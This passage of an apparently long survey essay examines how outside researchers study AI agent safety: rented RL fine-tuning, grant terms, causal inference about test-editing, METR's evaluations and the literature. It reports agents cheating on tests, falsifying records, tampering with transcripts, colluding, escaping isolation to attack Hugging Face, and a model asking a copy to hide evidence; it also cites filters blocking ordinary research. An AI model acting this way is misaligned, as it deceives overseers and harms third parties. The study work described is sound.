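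RL easily meets the condition about information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so the 102,400 rollouts in the example give the model at most 102,400 bits of feedback. At Tinker's default rank of 32, an adapter has 262,144 trainable numbers for a single 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, and a large model has many such blocks. The comparison is rough, but it suggests why a small adapter can hold what a model learns from a grader. Mehta and colleagues also achieved their reported gains by training only a LoRA adapter, though they didn't compare it with full training.

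All of this evidence is about how well the model does its task. Safety researchers want to know what else training changes, and two models with the same task score can differ in other ways. Emergent misalignment after RL might depend on the training method, as subliminal transfer did for Nief and colleagues, and full training could produce more or less of it than a rented run. An outsider who finds emergent misalignment in a rented run should therefore repeat at least one condition with full training, on a model small enough to afford, before drawing conclusions about developers' agents.

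Researchers can't run that repeat on Tinker, because the service still trains only LoRA adapters a year after launch. At launch, Thinking Machines listed full fine-tuning among the features it expected to add.

### Other providers and early users

Researchers who write a script for Tinker aren't entirely tied to it, because other companies have copied its calls. Baseten offers a service with the same main functions, billed by the token or run on GPUs reserved for one customer, and lets customers download checkpoints. Together AI offers xorl, a training server that a group can install. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes its client as compatible with Tinker's, and according to Together AI's *API Reference*, a session can train either a LoRA adapter or the full weights. A group with the GPUs to run xorl could compare the two methods using almost the same script. AgentScope documents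 a third system, TuFT, that uses similar calls. These alternatives make leaving Tinker less of a problem than Huynh suggests when he warns that a group that leaves has to rewrite its training code.

It is unclear how much safety research these services have produced. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* names Redwood Research among the first users, alongside groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, but doesn't link Redwood to a particular paper. When Thinking Machines invited safety researchers to apply for grants, it cited Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld study as an example of work on reward hacking, but didn't say that they or anyone else it cited had used Tinker. The clearest published case of safety research on a rented service is Cloud and colleagues' work, which used supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

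### Limits of a rented run

Customers can train only the models a vendor offers, and Tinker offers no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of its models have already been through their developers' RL. It has two base models, both small and from the Qwen family, and none of the Olmo 3 checkpoints. Researchers can use Tinker to observe how a finished agent changes under further training, but they can rarely start from the point where its developer began RL.

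Researchers who rent these services also have to find their own environments. Kourabi and Patel give a price of $20,000 for one cloned website, which would pay for three of the GPT-OSS 120B runs in the table. A group could rent enough computing power to train an office agent but lack a realistic environment to train it in.

Rented runs are still far smaller than a developer's. The DeepSeek unit that serves about 3 million sandboxes a day could supply a sandbox for every rollout in the 200-step example in about 50 minutes. If a behaviour emerges only after millions of varied rollouts, a rented run of this size could miss it, and the researchers wouldn't know whether more training would have produced it.

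### Grants and the vendor's terms

In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. The suggested topics include when narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour, whether early signs predict reward hacking, and whether small runs can predict the results of larger ones. At the prices in the table, a full grant pays for eight runs on GPT-OSS 120B, enough for proper repetition, but only one on Kimi K2.6. Still, a full grant is fifty times the $1,000 in API credits that Anthropic and OpenAI typically offered in 2025, and ten times the minimum research grant that Thinking Machines announced a month after Tinker's launch.

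Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* offers successful applicants up to six months of support for research relevant to the safety of open or closed models. Applications were due by September 25.

Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require grant holders to send the company any work that uses its materials or mentions it, and to get written approval before publishing. Because a paper that describes its methods properly has to name the service it used, the company can veto nearly every result. There is no sign that it has refused anyone, but a group that found a serious problem in one of the company's own models would need the company's permission to publish the finding. The terms also exclude employees of government bodies other than academic institutions, which would seem to rule out Golechha and colleagues at AISI. Researchers who pay for Tinker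 with other funds avoid the grant terms but are still bound by the service's ordinary terms.

Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the company can change prices, remove models or suspend a customer at any time. It promises not to train on customers' data, and after most terminations it will try to keep their files available for 30 days.

In July 2026, the combined cost of generating and training on a million tokens with GPT-OSS 120B rose from $0.96 to $1.58, according to Huynh's figures. Excluding rereading, this raised the cost of the example run from about $2,000 to $3,200. A group that had budgeted for five seeds in June would have been able to afford only three in August.

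Rented services also retire models. In June 2026, eight months after launching, Tinker retired Llama 3.3 70B, which Jose and Stastny had used, and by mid-July it had also retired Kimi K2.5, which Yudelson and Ivanov had trained. Thinking Machines advises customers in *Model Deprecations* not to depend on any particular model. That advice suits a business that wants the best coding assistant, but a researcher repeating an experiment needs the same model, and the recommended replacement for Llama 3.3 is a Qwen model. The loss is less serious than at OpenAI, because the original weights remain public and customers can download their adapters, so anyone with enough GPUs can combine them years later. Researchers should download every checkpoint they may want to compare, since they may not be able to recreate it.

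Usage rules could also hinder some experiments. Thinking Machines wants grant holders to study fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. But its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids removing safeguards from the company's own Inkling models to produce prohibited content, such as malicious code, and makes no general exception for research. A written agreement can override the policy, and anyone planning to train an Inkling model to misbehave should get one before using their credits.

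## Observing finished agents from outside

Researchers who can't train an agent, even on a rented service, can still use one that a developer has finished training. With closed models, this is usually all they can do. They can count how often the agent misbehaves, but working out whether its training caused this is much harder.

### Why an agent edits a test

Suppose a researcher gives a coding agent 100 bugs to fix, and in 30 of the rollouts it rewrites a failing test so that the test passes and the bug stays. There are at least three possible causes:

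- The agent learned it in RL. The grader ran whatever tests it found in the project's folder, so rollouts that changed the tests earned full reward.
- The model copied it from text. Public code contains many changes in which programmers edited a test, often because the test was out of date.
- The scaffold led the agent to it. The researcher's instructions say to continue until every test passes, and the loop sends the agent back to work whenever one fails.

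Each of these could produce a rate of 30%. To compare RL with text, for example, the researcher would calculate

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result if RL) / P(result if text)

If both explanations predict about 30 edits in 100 rollouts, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Another thousand rollouts would give a more precise estimate of the rate, but the fraction would still be 1. The researcher needs a situation in which the explanations predict different rates.

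The scaffold is the easiest cause to test, because the researcher wrote it. If deleting the instruction to make every test pass cuts the rate of test editing from 30% to 5%, the instruction was a cause. Training may still be a cause too, since RL may have taught this model to edit tests whenever someone tells it to make them pass. Another model might never respond that way. All three causes may also work together, with training text supplying the idea, RL making the behavior common, and the scaffold triggering it.

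A prompt can help separate the other two explanations. The researcher could tell the agent that a hidden copy of the original tests will decide the result. An agent that edits tests to satisfy a grader should then stop, because the edits no longer help, while one that imitates human programmers has less reason to stop. But models also learn about graders and reward hacking from ordinary text, so an agent that stops may not have learned to edit tests for a grader in RL.

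| What the researcher varies | What a change in the rate suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, such as a ban on editing tests | The behaviour depends on instructions | Why the model responds to them this way |
| Scaffold, such as the developer's own harness instead of a home-made one | The tools or the loop contribute | Whether RL in a similar harness taught the behaviour |
| Reasoning budget | Longer thought encourages or prevents the edits | What the model thought about, if the developer hides it |
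| Version of the model | Something the developer changed matters | Which of the many changes it was |
| Base and finished versions of an open-weight model | Training after the base stage matters | Which stage was responsible |
| Checkpoints from one RL run | The behaviour grew or shrank during RL | Which environments rewarded it |
| RL rerun with one environment repaired | That environment was a cause | Whether other environments had the same effect |

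Anyone with an account can vary an agent's prompt and scaffold, and often its reasoning budget and model version. Developers seldom share the material needed to compare checkpoints, as OpenAI and Apollo did with o3, or to rerun the training.

Even the simple comparisons need enough rollouts. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed under each condition is roughly

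n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 30% to 5% in how often an agent does something under two different prompts takes 33 rollouts with each prompt, but detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700 with each. At a dollar per rollout, the second comparison costs about $1,400, more than a typical $1,000 grant of API credits.

### The argument against closed models

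*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that closed models are unsuitable for most research that tries to draw general conclusions about language models. It gives three reasons.

First, a product can change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Companies also withdraw old versions.

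Another reason is that users see the output of a whole system, which may include a hidden system prompt, filters, search tools and more than one model, so they can't tell which part produced a given behaviour. The last reason is that a closed system returns little besides text. Some APIs give a few token probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that provides the full distribution or any of the model's internal activity.

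They conclude that one well-documented run of a closed model is enough to show that the system can do something. Researchers could measure how a model generally behaves, or compare it with another, only if providers fixed these problems. So a transcript of an agent rewriting a test shows that the product can do this, but not that next month's version will, or that the model would do it without the company's hidden instructions.

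An obvious objection is that the most capable models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues reply that claims about a closed model's superiority rest on comparisons they consider unreliable. This is a good answer to someone who picks a closed model because it tops a ranking, but a weaker one to someone who wants to know how an agent that companies already use behaves, since reliable results about Olmo 3 may not apply to Claude. Michaelov and colleagues partly accept this point. They think deployed products are the right thing to study when the question is about their effects on people or the harm they could do, provided researchers don't generalise too far.

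Open weights don't settle questions about training either. As Michaelov and colleagues note, such questions often need training data, checkpoints and gradients as well.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had much better access than an ordinary customer when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. But the model cheated so often that METR couldn't produce a measurement it trusted.

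METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The estimate of h for a strong model depends heavily on the longest tasks, because the model completes most of the short ones. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take a human eight hours or more.

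On these tasks, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run in the same simple scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score such attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
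|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Too far outside the reliable range to be useful |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the estimates robust, and each way of handling cheating has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a quicker way. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equal to working it out. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and it leaves a biased sample if the model tends to cheat when it can't find an honest solution.

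Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the 11.3-hour result with those of earlier models and places GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6. That ranking holds only under the usual scoring rule. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

In November 2025, METR put the horizon of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes. The June figure is about four times as long, but the two are hard to compare because METR enlarged its task collection between the evaluations. The difference could reflect the new tasks, better abilities and more frequent cheating, which lowers the score under the usual rule.

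For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to OpenAI's own coding harness and answers to a risk questionnaire. This access helped METR detect the cheating, but it didn't include checkpoints or training environments. METR notes that its scaffold prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Its cheating result therefore describes GPT-5.6 Sol in that setting and doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from RL.

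OpenAI told METR about internal incidents of misconduct, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR finds it reassuring that the model misbehaved this openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since that model could have learned to evade monitoring.

The argument is reasonable, but it means that a low rate of cheating isn't reassuring by itself. METR says testing before release can't settle the matter without deep access to the company's internal systems. Its argument also relies on OpenAI not training models to make their reasoning look better. OpenAI tries to avoid this, but it accidentally graded the reasoning in some of its RL runs.

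### Outsiders with the company's records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack.

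The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

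Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, and they interviewed nine of its researchers, but they didn't run the agents themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, which took about $400,000 in free credits.

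Using the records, investigators could trace a message to the agent that wrote it, read why that agent had joined the attack, and see what it did next. No outsider could have done this with an ordinary account. The investigators found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts and that about 7% had falsified part of the record of their own commands, in what looked like small tests.

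OpenAI selected the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can show how agents carried out an attack, but it would overstate the proportion that took part because it leaves out agents that kept away. At the investigators' request, OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they attacked anything. METR checked this set by tracing 100 random messages back to the agents that posted them, and estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

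METR could not establish why the agents behaved this way, and the origin of the behaviour in training was not among the seven questions it had agreed on with OpenAI beforehand. Still, the report illustrates the inference problem. The agents worked hard to falsify their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests they may have learned this in RL, since OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. They may instead have picked it up from the published paper on ExploitGym or from general knowledge of how scorers work.

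Hiding the paper from some agents would have tested part of this, but about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so METR could not run it. Investigators would have needed checkpoints to test the RL explanation and to study why the agents cooperated. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some settings, which might explain why they followed instructions on the message board, but investigating this was also out of scope.

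Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records introduced errors too. The model missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators checked what they could by hand but say they can't rule out that it misled them.

### Who controls the evidence

METR took no payment for either study, but OpenAI had some control over what both reports said. For the June evaluation, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For the July investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 direct excerpts of raw reasoning and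 withheld some details of how the internal model was trained.

METR acknowledges that while editing the report, its staff kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says testers have to stay on the companies' good side because access is voluntary.

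Later exercises varied in how much readers could check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

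METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer. The three done without company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights are public.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Most outside researchers don't get the raw reasoning that METR had. The same edit to a test may be an honest mistake if the agent first wrote that the test contradicts the documentation, but is probably cheating if it wrote that the grader runs only that file. Without the reasoning, a researcher can't tell from the edit which happened.

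A summary is better than nothing, but it may leave out the most revealing detail. In the Hugging Face investigation, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and METR calls the account substantially misleading. Another copy, asked by the investigators to review the episode, wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. The investigators caught this because they could consult the original transcript, which isn't available to a customer who gets only summaries.

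Raw reasoning can also fail to reveal hacking. Kimi K2.5 learned to hack in the MATS experiments without ever announcing it, so the absence of incriminating thoughts doesn't show that an agent is honest. Researchers can also limit how long the model may think and measure how often it edits tests. If it edits them less often, it may need to reason its way to the exploit, whereas an unchanged rate suggests that it may now edit them without reasoning about it first. Neither result shows where the behaviour came from.

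### Model changes and safety filters

An unannounced update can ruin a comparison. If a researcher runs one prompt on Monday and another on Friday, and the company changes the model on Wednesday, a difference caused by the update may look like an effect of the prompt. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording the version and date of every run. Alternating the two prompts throughout the week is a stronger precaution, because an update then affects both about equally. Repeating a small fixed set of tasks at the beginning and end can show that something changed, but can't identify the change.

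Safety filters cause a different error. Suppose an agent would misbehave in 30 of 100 rollouts, and a filter blocks half of those 30. A researcher who discards the blocked rollouts counts 15 cases in 85, or 18%, and might underestimate how often the model would misbehave without the filter. Counting every blocked rollout as misbehaviour can overstate the rate, because filters also stop harmless work. METR avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had access to the version without safeguards.

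Filters can also obstruct the analysis. When METR's investigators first used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts, its cyber filters interfered. OpenAI switched them off, which METR calls crucial. Someone studying similar transcripts with an ordinary account might have been unable to continue.

It is hard to say how common such problems are. The evidence includes unverified comments from mid-2026 on an online forum for AI safety researchers. One commenter wrote that cyber filters had become a major obstacle to their safety research, including on Claude Opus 4.8. Another said they had given up using Claude Fable 5 for work related to pretraining, even with toy models, because it blocked ordinary-looking requests. But a third reported using about two million tokens on similar work without a refusal. According to another comment, Apollo had no access to Fable 5 without its filters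 on AI research.

Many of the complaints were about models used as research assistants. A researcher whose assistant refuses to help can switch to another model, but this doesn't work for someone studying the model that refuses.

### Late releases and short tests

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, it limited the preview to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). METR published its evaluation the same day, but most researchers could not yet try to reproduce it because they had no access to the model. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks.

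Some models never reach the public. OpenAI didn't intend to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models speeding up Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 were also unreleased, and had finished training between July and October. Ordinary users can't experiment on such models, and only invited investigators can examine what the models did. The July attack supports an argument that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, makes in Axios: public release is no longer the important threshold, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

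Even invited testers may have too little time. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share one access point with a usage limit. The comparison between rates of 10% and 15% would take about 1,400 rollouts. If each rollout uses a million tokens and the limit is 200,000 tokens a minute, the comparison would use the whole limit for almost five days, leaving no capacity for other tests or for repeating a suspicious result. OpenAI eventually allowed the Hugging Face investigators 400 million tokens a minute, 2,000 times the limit in this example.

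Testers under this kind of pressure will probably concentrate on what the agent can do, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Explaining why the agent behaves as it does takes more comparisons and is easier to put off.

### Terms of use and the safe-harbour proposal

Researchers who use ordinary accounts also risk losing them, because finding out whether an agent will cheat or help with an attack may require provoking behaviour that the company's terms forbid. The most detailed account of this problem is *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025). They reviewed seven developers' policies and found that none offered comprehensive protection for independent research. Companies could suspend the accounts of researchers who tested for dangerous behaviour, or even sue them. Klyman and colleagues say the threat of suspension alone makes some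 researchers avoid certain topics.

Several companies had programmes that gave researchers special access, but they generally chose the participants themselves, which creates a risk of favouritism. Legal protection applied mostly to research on conventional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. A researcher who showed that a model would help to write malware might not be protected.

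Klyman and colleagues propose a safe harbour with two parts. In the legal part, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, obey the law and report flaws responsibly. In the United States, this would mainly limit how companies use computer-fraud and copyright law against them. The technical part would protect vetted researchers from account suspensions and similar restrictions, with outside reviewers helping to decide who qualifies. If companies refuse, they say, lawmakers should require the safe harbour. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

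In response, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Anthropic started paying rewards for new, widely applicable ways around its safeguards in high-risk areas such as biological weapons. These rewards encourage people to look for such methods, but they don't protect researchers who study deception or test-editing. Cohere already allowed deliberate attacks on its models as long as researchers disclosed flaws properly, but it made no explicit legal promise. Meta kept the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so researchers could not know in advance whether they were protected.

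The review covered models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and companies may have changed their terms since. Klyman and colleagues acknowledge the hardest practical problem, which is that a company has to distinguish a researcher testing an attack from a criminal who claims to be one. Checking people beforehand makes this easier but slows the research, while checking only after a suspension stops a project until someone reviews the appeal.

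Agents create a further difficulty because, unlike chatbots, they can act on other people's systems. A developer can promise not to sue a researcher whose experiment goes wrong, but it can't make that promise on behalf of another company, such as Hugging Face. Researchers who study hacking by agents would still need secure sandboxes, and in the July attack even OpenAI's agents escaped theirs.

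## What the published safety literature covers and misses

If access determines which experiments outside researchers can run, it should also affect what gets published. Several groups have counted safety papers by topic, method or affiliation. None of them separated studies of prompted agents from studies in which researchers trained an agent, so nobody knows how agent-safety research divides between the two.

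### Counts of safety papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) contains the largest count of safety papers, made to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

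In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) had earlier sorted into categories 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The two sets of categories match only roughly.

| Topic | Company papers (Delaney and colleagues) | Conference papers (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave as intended, and supervising them when their work is hard to judge | 31 (39%) | 511 (23%) |
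| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 761 (35%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 (11%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Safety of several agents together | 0 | 19 (0.9%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Control, or limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 2 (0.1%) |

Silva found another 14 papers on scheming and deception. The method lowers these counts, which look tiny next to the attention such topics get. Silva assigns each paper a single topic, so one that builds a model organism to study deception counts under only one. Silva also excludes preprints, workshop papers and company reports, where much of the work on agent training first appears. It is also not always clear which papers count as safety research. A second language model agreed only moderately with the first about which papers were centrally concerned with safety or ethics, although a human reviewer sided with the first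 in 29 of 34 disagreements.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five companies and six American universities up to March 2025. The universities had 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies had 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew more citations for this work than any of the universities. A keyword search for behavioural risks, including reward hacking, flattery and persuasion, found the equivalent of 16 university papers and 6 company papers after dividing credit among co-authors. That is about 0.4% of each group's research on generative AI. If lack of access were the main reason for the shortage, the companies should have published a larger share than the universities. However, the companies may have done such work without publishing it, and the search ended before most of the research on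 RL-trained agents appeared.

### The argument from cost

The argument that access has skewed the field has four steps:

1. Researchers use cheap methods more than expensive ones.
2. Prompting a finished model is much cheaper than training an agent.
3. Some risks arise during training.
4. Published research therefore neglects those risks, and its findings on prompted agents will date as developers change how they build agents.

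Silva's figures partly support the claim about cheap methods. Almost 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while about 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. But researchers clearly do more than send prompts, since 38% of the papers analyse a model's internals, which requires its weights, and 18% are mainly about alignment training. Interpretability can also be cheap, because a small open model fits on one GPU, so cost may push researchers towards small models as much as towards prompting. This is a guess, as Silva doesn't report model sizes.

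*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers from across the sciences that cite large general-purpose models. It distinguishes papers that use a model unchanged from papers that extend one, for instance by fine-tuning it. Between 2018–2022 and 2023–2025, the share that extended a model fell from 17.0% to 14.9%, and the share that used one unchanged rose from 17.8% to 21.4%. This is the closest available measure of a shift away from training, but it includes biologists who just want a working tool and has no separate figure for safety research.

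In the same study, papers that acknowledged cloud or API credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model than comparable papers without credits. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to use one and 1.1 points more likely to extend a model. The form of support may explain these differences, because a GPU runs any model the researcher can download, whereas credits buy time only on one company's platform.

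But researchers who already want a closed model have more reason to apply for credits. Model size accounts for about half of the 3.8-point difference, and among papers with complete information on the authors' countries, the difference shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Trišović and Sivaloganathan claim only an association. Bucknall and Trager's interviews with academics are better evidence that access steers safety research, although the sample was small.

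The difference in cost between prompting and training has also narrowed. At a dollar per rollout, distinguishing a 10% rate of misbehaviour from a 15% rate costs about $1,400. In late 2026, 24 steps of RL with GPT-OSS 120B cost around $700 on Tinker. Researchers still have to test the model after training it, and longer runs cost far more, but the cost of computing power alone no longer explains why a group would choose prompting. The lack of realistic environments and of people who can keep a training run working probably matters more.

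### Whether the literature neglects training

The o3 checkpoints are good evidence that some worrying behaviors, such as reasoning about graders, increase during training. Researchers studying only the released model could not have seen that increase.

It is harder to show that lack of access is why published research neglects such risks. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities, or putting several agents together and watching them, takes little more than prompting. Yet Silva found only 11 papers on the first topic and 19 on the second, compared with 398 on alignment training, which usually needs more access. Something other than access must explain the low counts. The work may be too new for the main tracks of conferences, or reviewers may prefer a new method with a benchmark to a report on how one product behaves.

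A better count would cover agent-safety papers of every kind, including preprints and company reports. For each paper, it would record who owned the model, whether the researchers changed any weights, and whether they investigated when a behaviour arose or what caused it. Until such a count exists, individual studies can only illustrate the choices that outsiders make.

In *Evaluating Whether AI Models Would Sabotage AI Safety Research*, AISI ran four Claude models in Anthropic's coding harness on 270 scenarios that imitated research at an AI developer. None sabotaged the work unprompted. When the models had to continue work that already contained sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time. AISI could measure this behavior in a strong agent but couldn't trace it to any part of the agent's training.

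*Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. The model trained on ordinary data chose misaligned actions 45% of the time on multiple-choice tests, compared with 9% for one also trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI. Because the study controlled the training data, it could identify exactly what caused the difference, but its models were far less capable than frontier models and only answered questions.

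### How quickly findings date

Developers increasingly train agents to plan their own steps, so findings about fixed sequences of prompts may soon apply to systems few people use. But these agents still run in scaffolds, which can greatly change their performance.

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts agents in unfamiliar interactive environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which isn't tailored to any company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it has available at each step. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models.

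The 37-point difference strongly suggests that scaffolds still matter after training, so they are still worth studying. But the higher score depended on features designed by the developer, so agents that researchers run in scaffolds they build themselves may behave quite differently from the one customers use. ARC-AGI-3 measures ability, so the example doesn't show that changing the scaffold would change how often an agent cheats or deceives.

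Studies of training also go out of date, sometimes faster. The reward-seeking results on o3 appeared long after the model's release, and Tinker has already retired two models that outside researchers had used to study reward hacking. By contrast, a researcher with a good test for prompted agents can run it on a new model as soon as the model is available. The test remains useful until models learn to recognise it, even though the old results lose their value. Explanations should last longer than either results or tests, though they may not hold for every model, as the mixed results with inoculation prompting suggest.

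Surveys of the field can also go out of date. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would have little additional incentive to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety, or systems that are safe by design. The prediction already looks wrong for model organisms. Anthropic has since trained a model to reward hack in order to study the consequences, and OpenAI and Apollo built models with known loyalties to check their measure of reward-seeking. The attack on Hugging Face also gave OpenAI an obvious reason to study how agents behave together.

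### What each side leaves out

Companies have several reasons to keep safety research private. Delaney and colleagues point out that a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it helps competitors. Some results would show attackers which defences they have to beat. Sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper.

Strauss and colleagues add that the people best placed to see problems in a product work for the company that sells it, which has financial reasons to play down those problems. They found some evidence of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. Competition may be one reason, but DeepMind also became less of a pure research lab during this period, when it took on responsibility for the Gemini product.

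Outsiders leave things out as well, especially experiments that found nothing. Suppose an effect really appears in a share p of all experiments, researchers publish a positive result with probability a, and they publish a null result with probability b. Then

share of published experiments that show the effect = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Selective publication could make developers and outside researchers appear to disagree even when their experiments found the same thing. If a type of misbehaviour appears in 30% of each group's experiments, and outsiders publish 90% of their positive results but only 30% of their null ones, 56% of their published experiments will show it. A developer might have the opposite preference, because finding misbehaviour in its own model is embarrassing. If it publishes 30% of its positive results and 90% of its null ones, only 12.5% of its published experiments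 will show the misbehaviour.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. One commenter described private failures to reproduce Anthropic's reward-hacking result, which would fit the pattern for outsiders. The pattern for developers is less certain, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published unflattering results.

Dependence on companies' goodwill also distorts the literature, as METR acknowledged in its report on the Hugging Face attack. Researchers who use a company's credits may feel similar pressure when choosing a topic, but Trišović and Sivaloganathan's figures on credits concern the choice of model and don't show such pressure.

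Outside researchers study topics that companies tend to neglect. In the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, the universities produced 2.3 times as much research on generative AI as the companies, but more than six times as many papers on misinformation (53 to 8). Most of the research on bias also came from universities.

Silva examines a subject that both companies and academic safety researchers have largely ignored. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black communities, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, partly because Silva's rules generally assign social bias to AI ethics. Some AI ethics papers found, without needing a frontier training run, that safety measures such as toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. Anyone who looked only at papers labelled "safety" would miss these side effects.

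### Automated researchers

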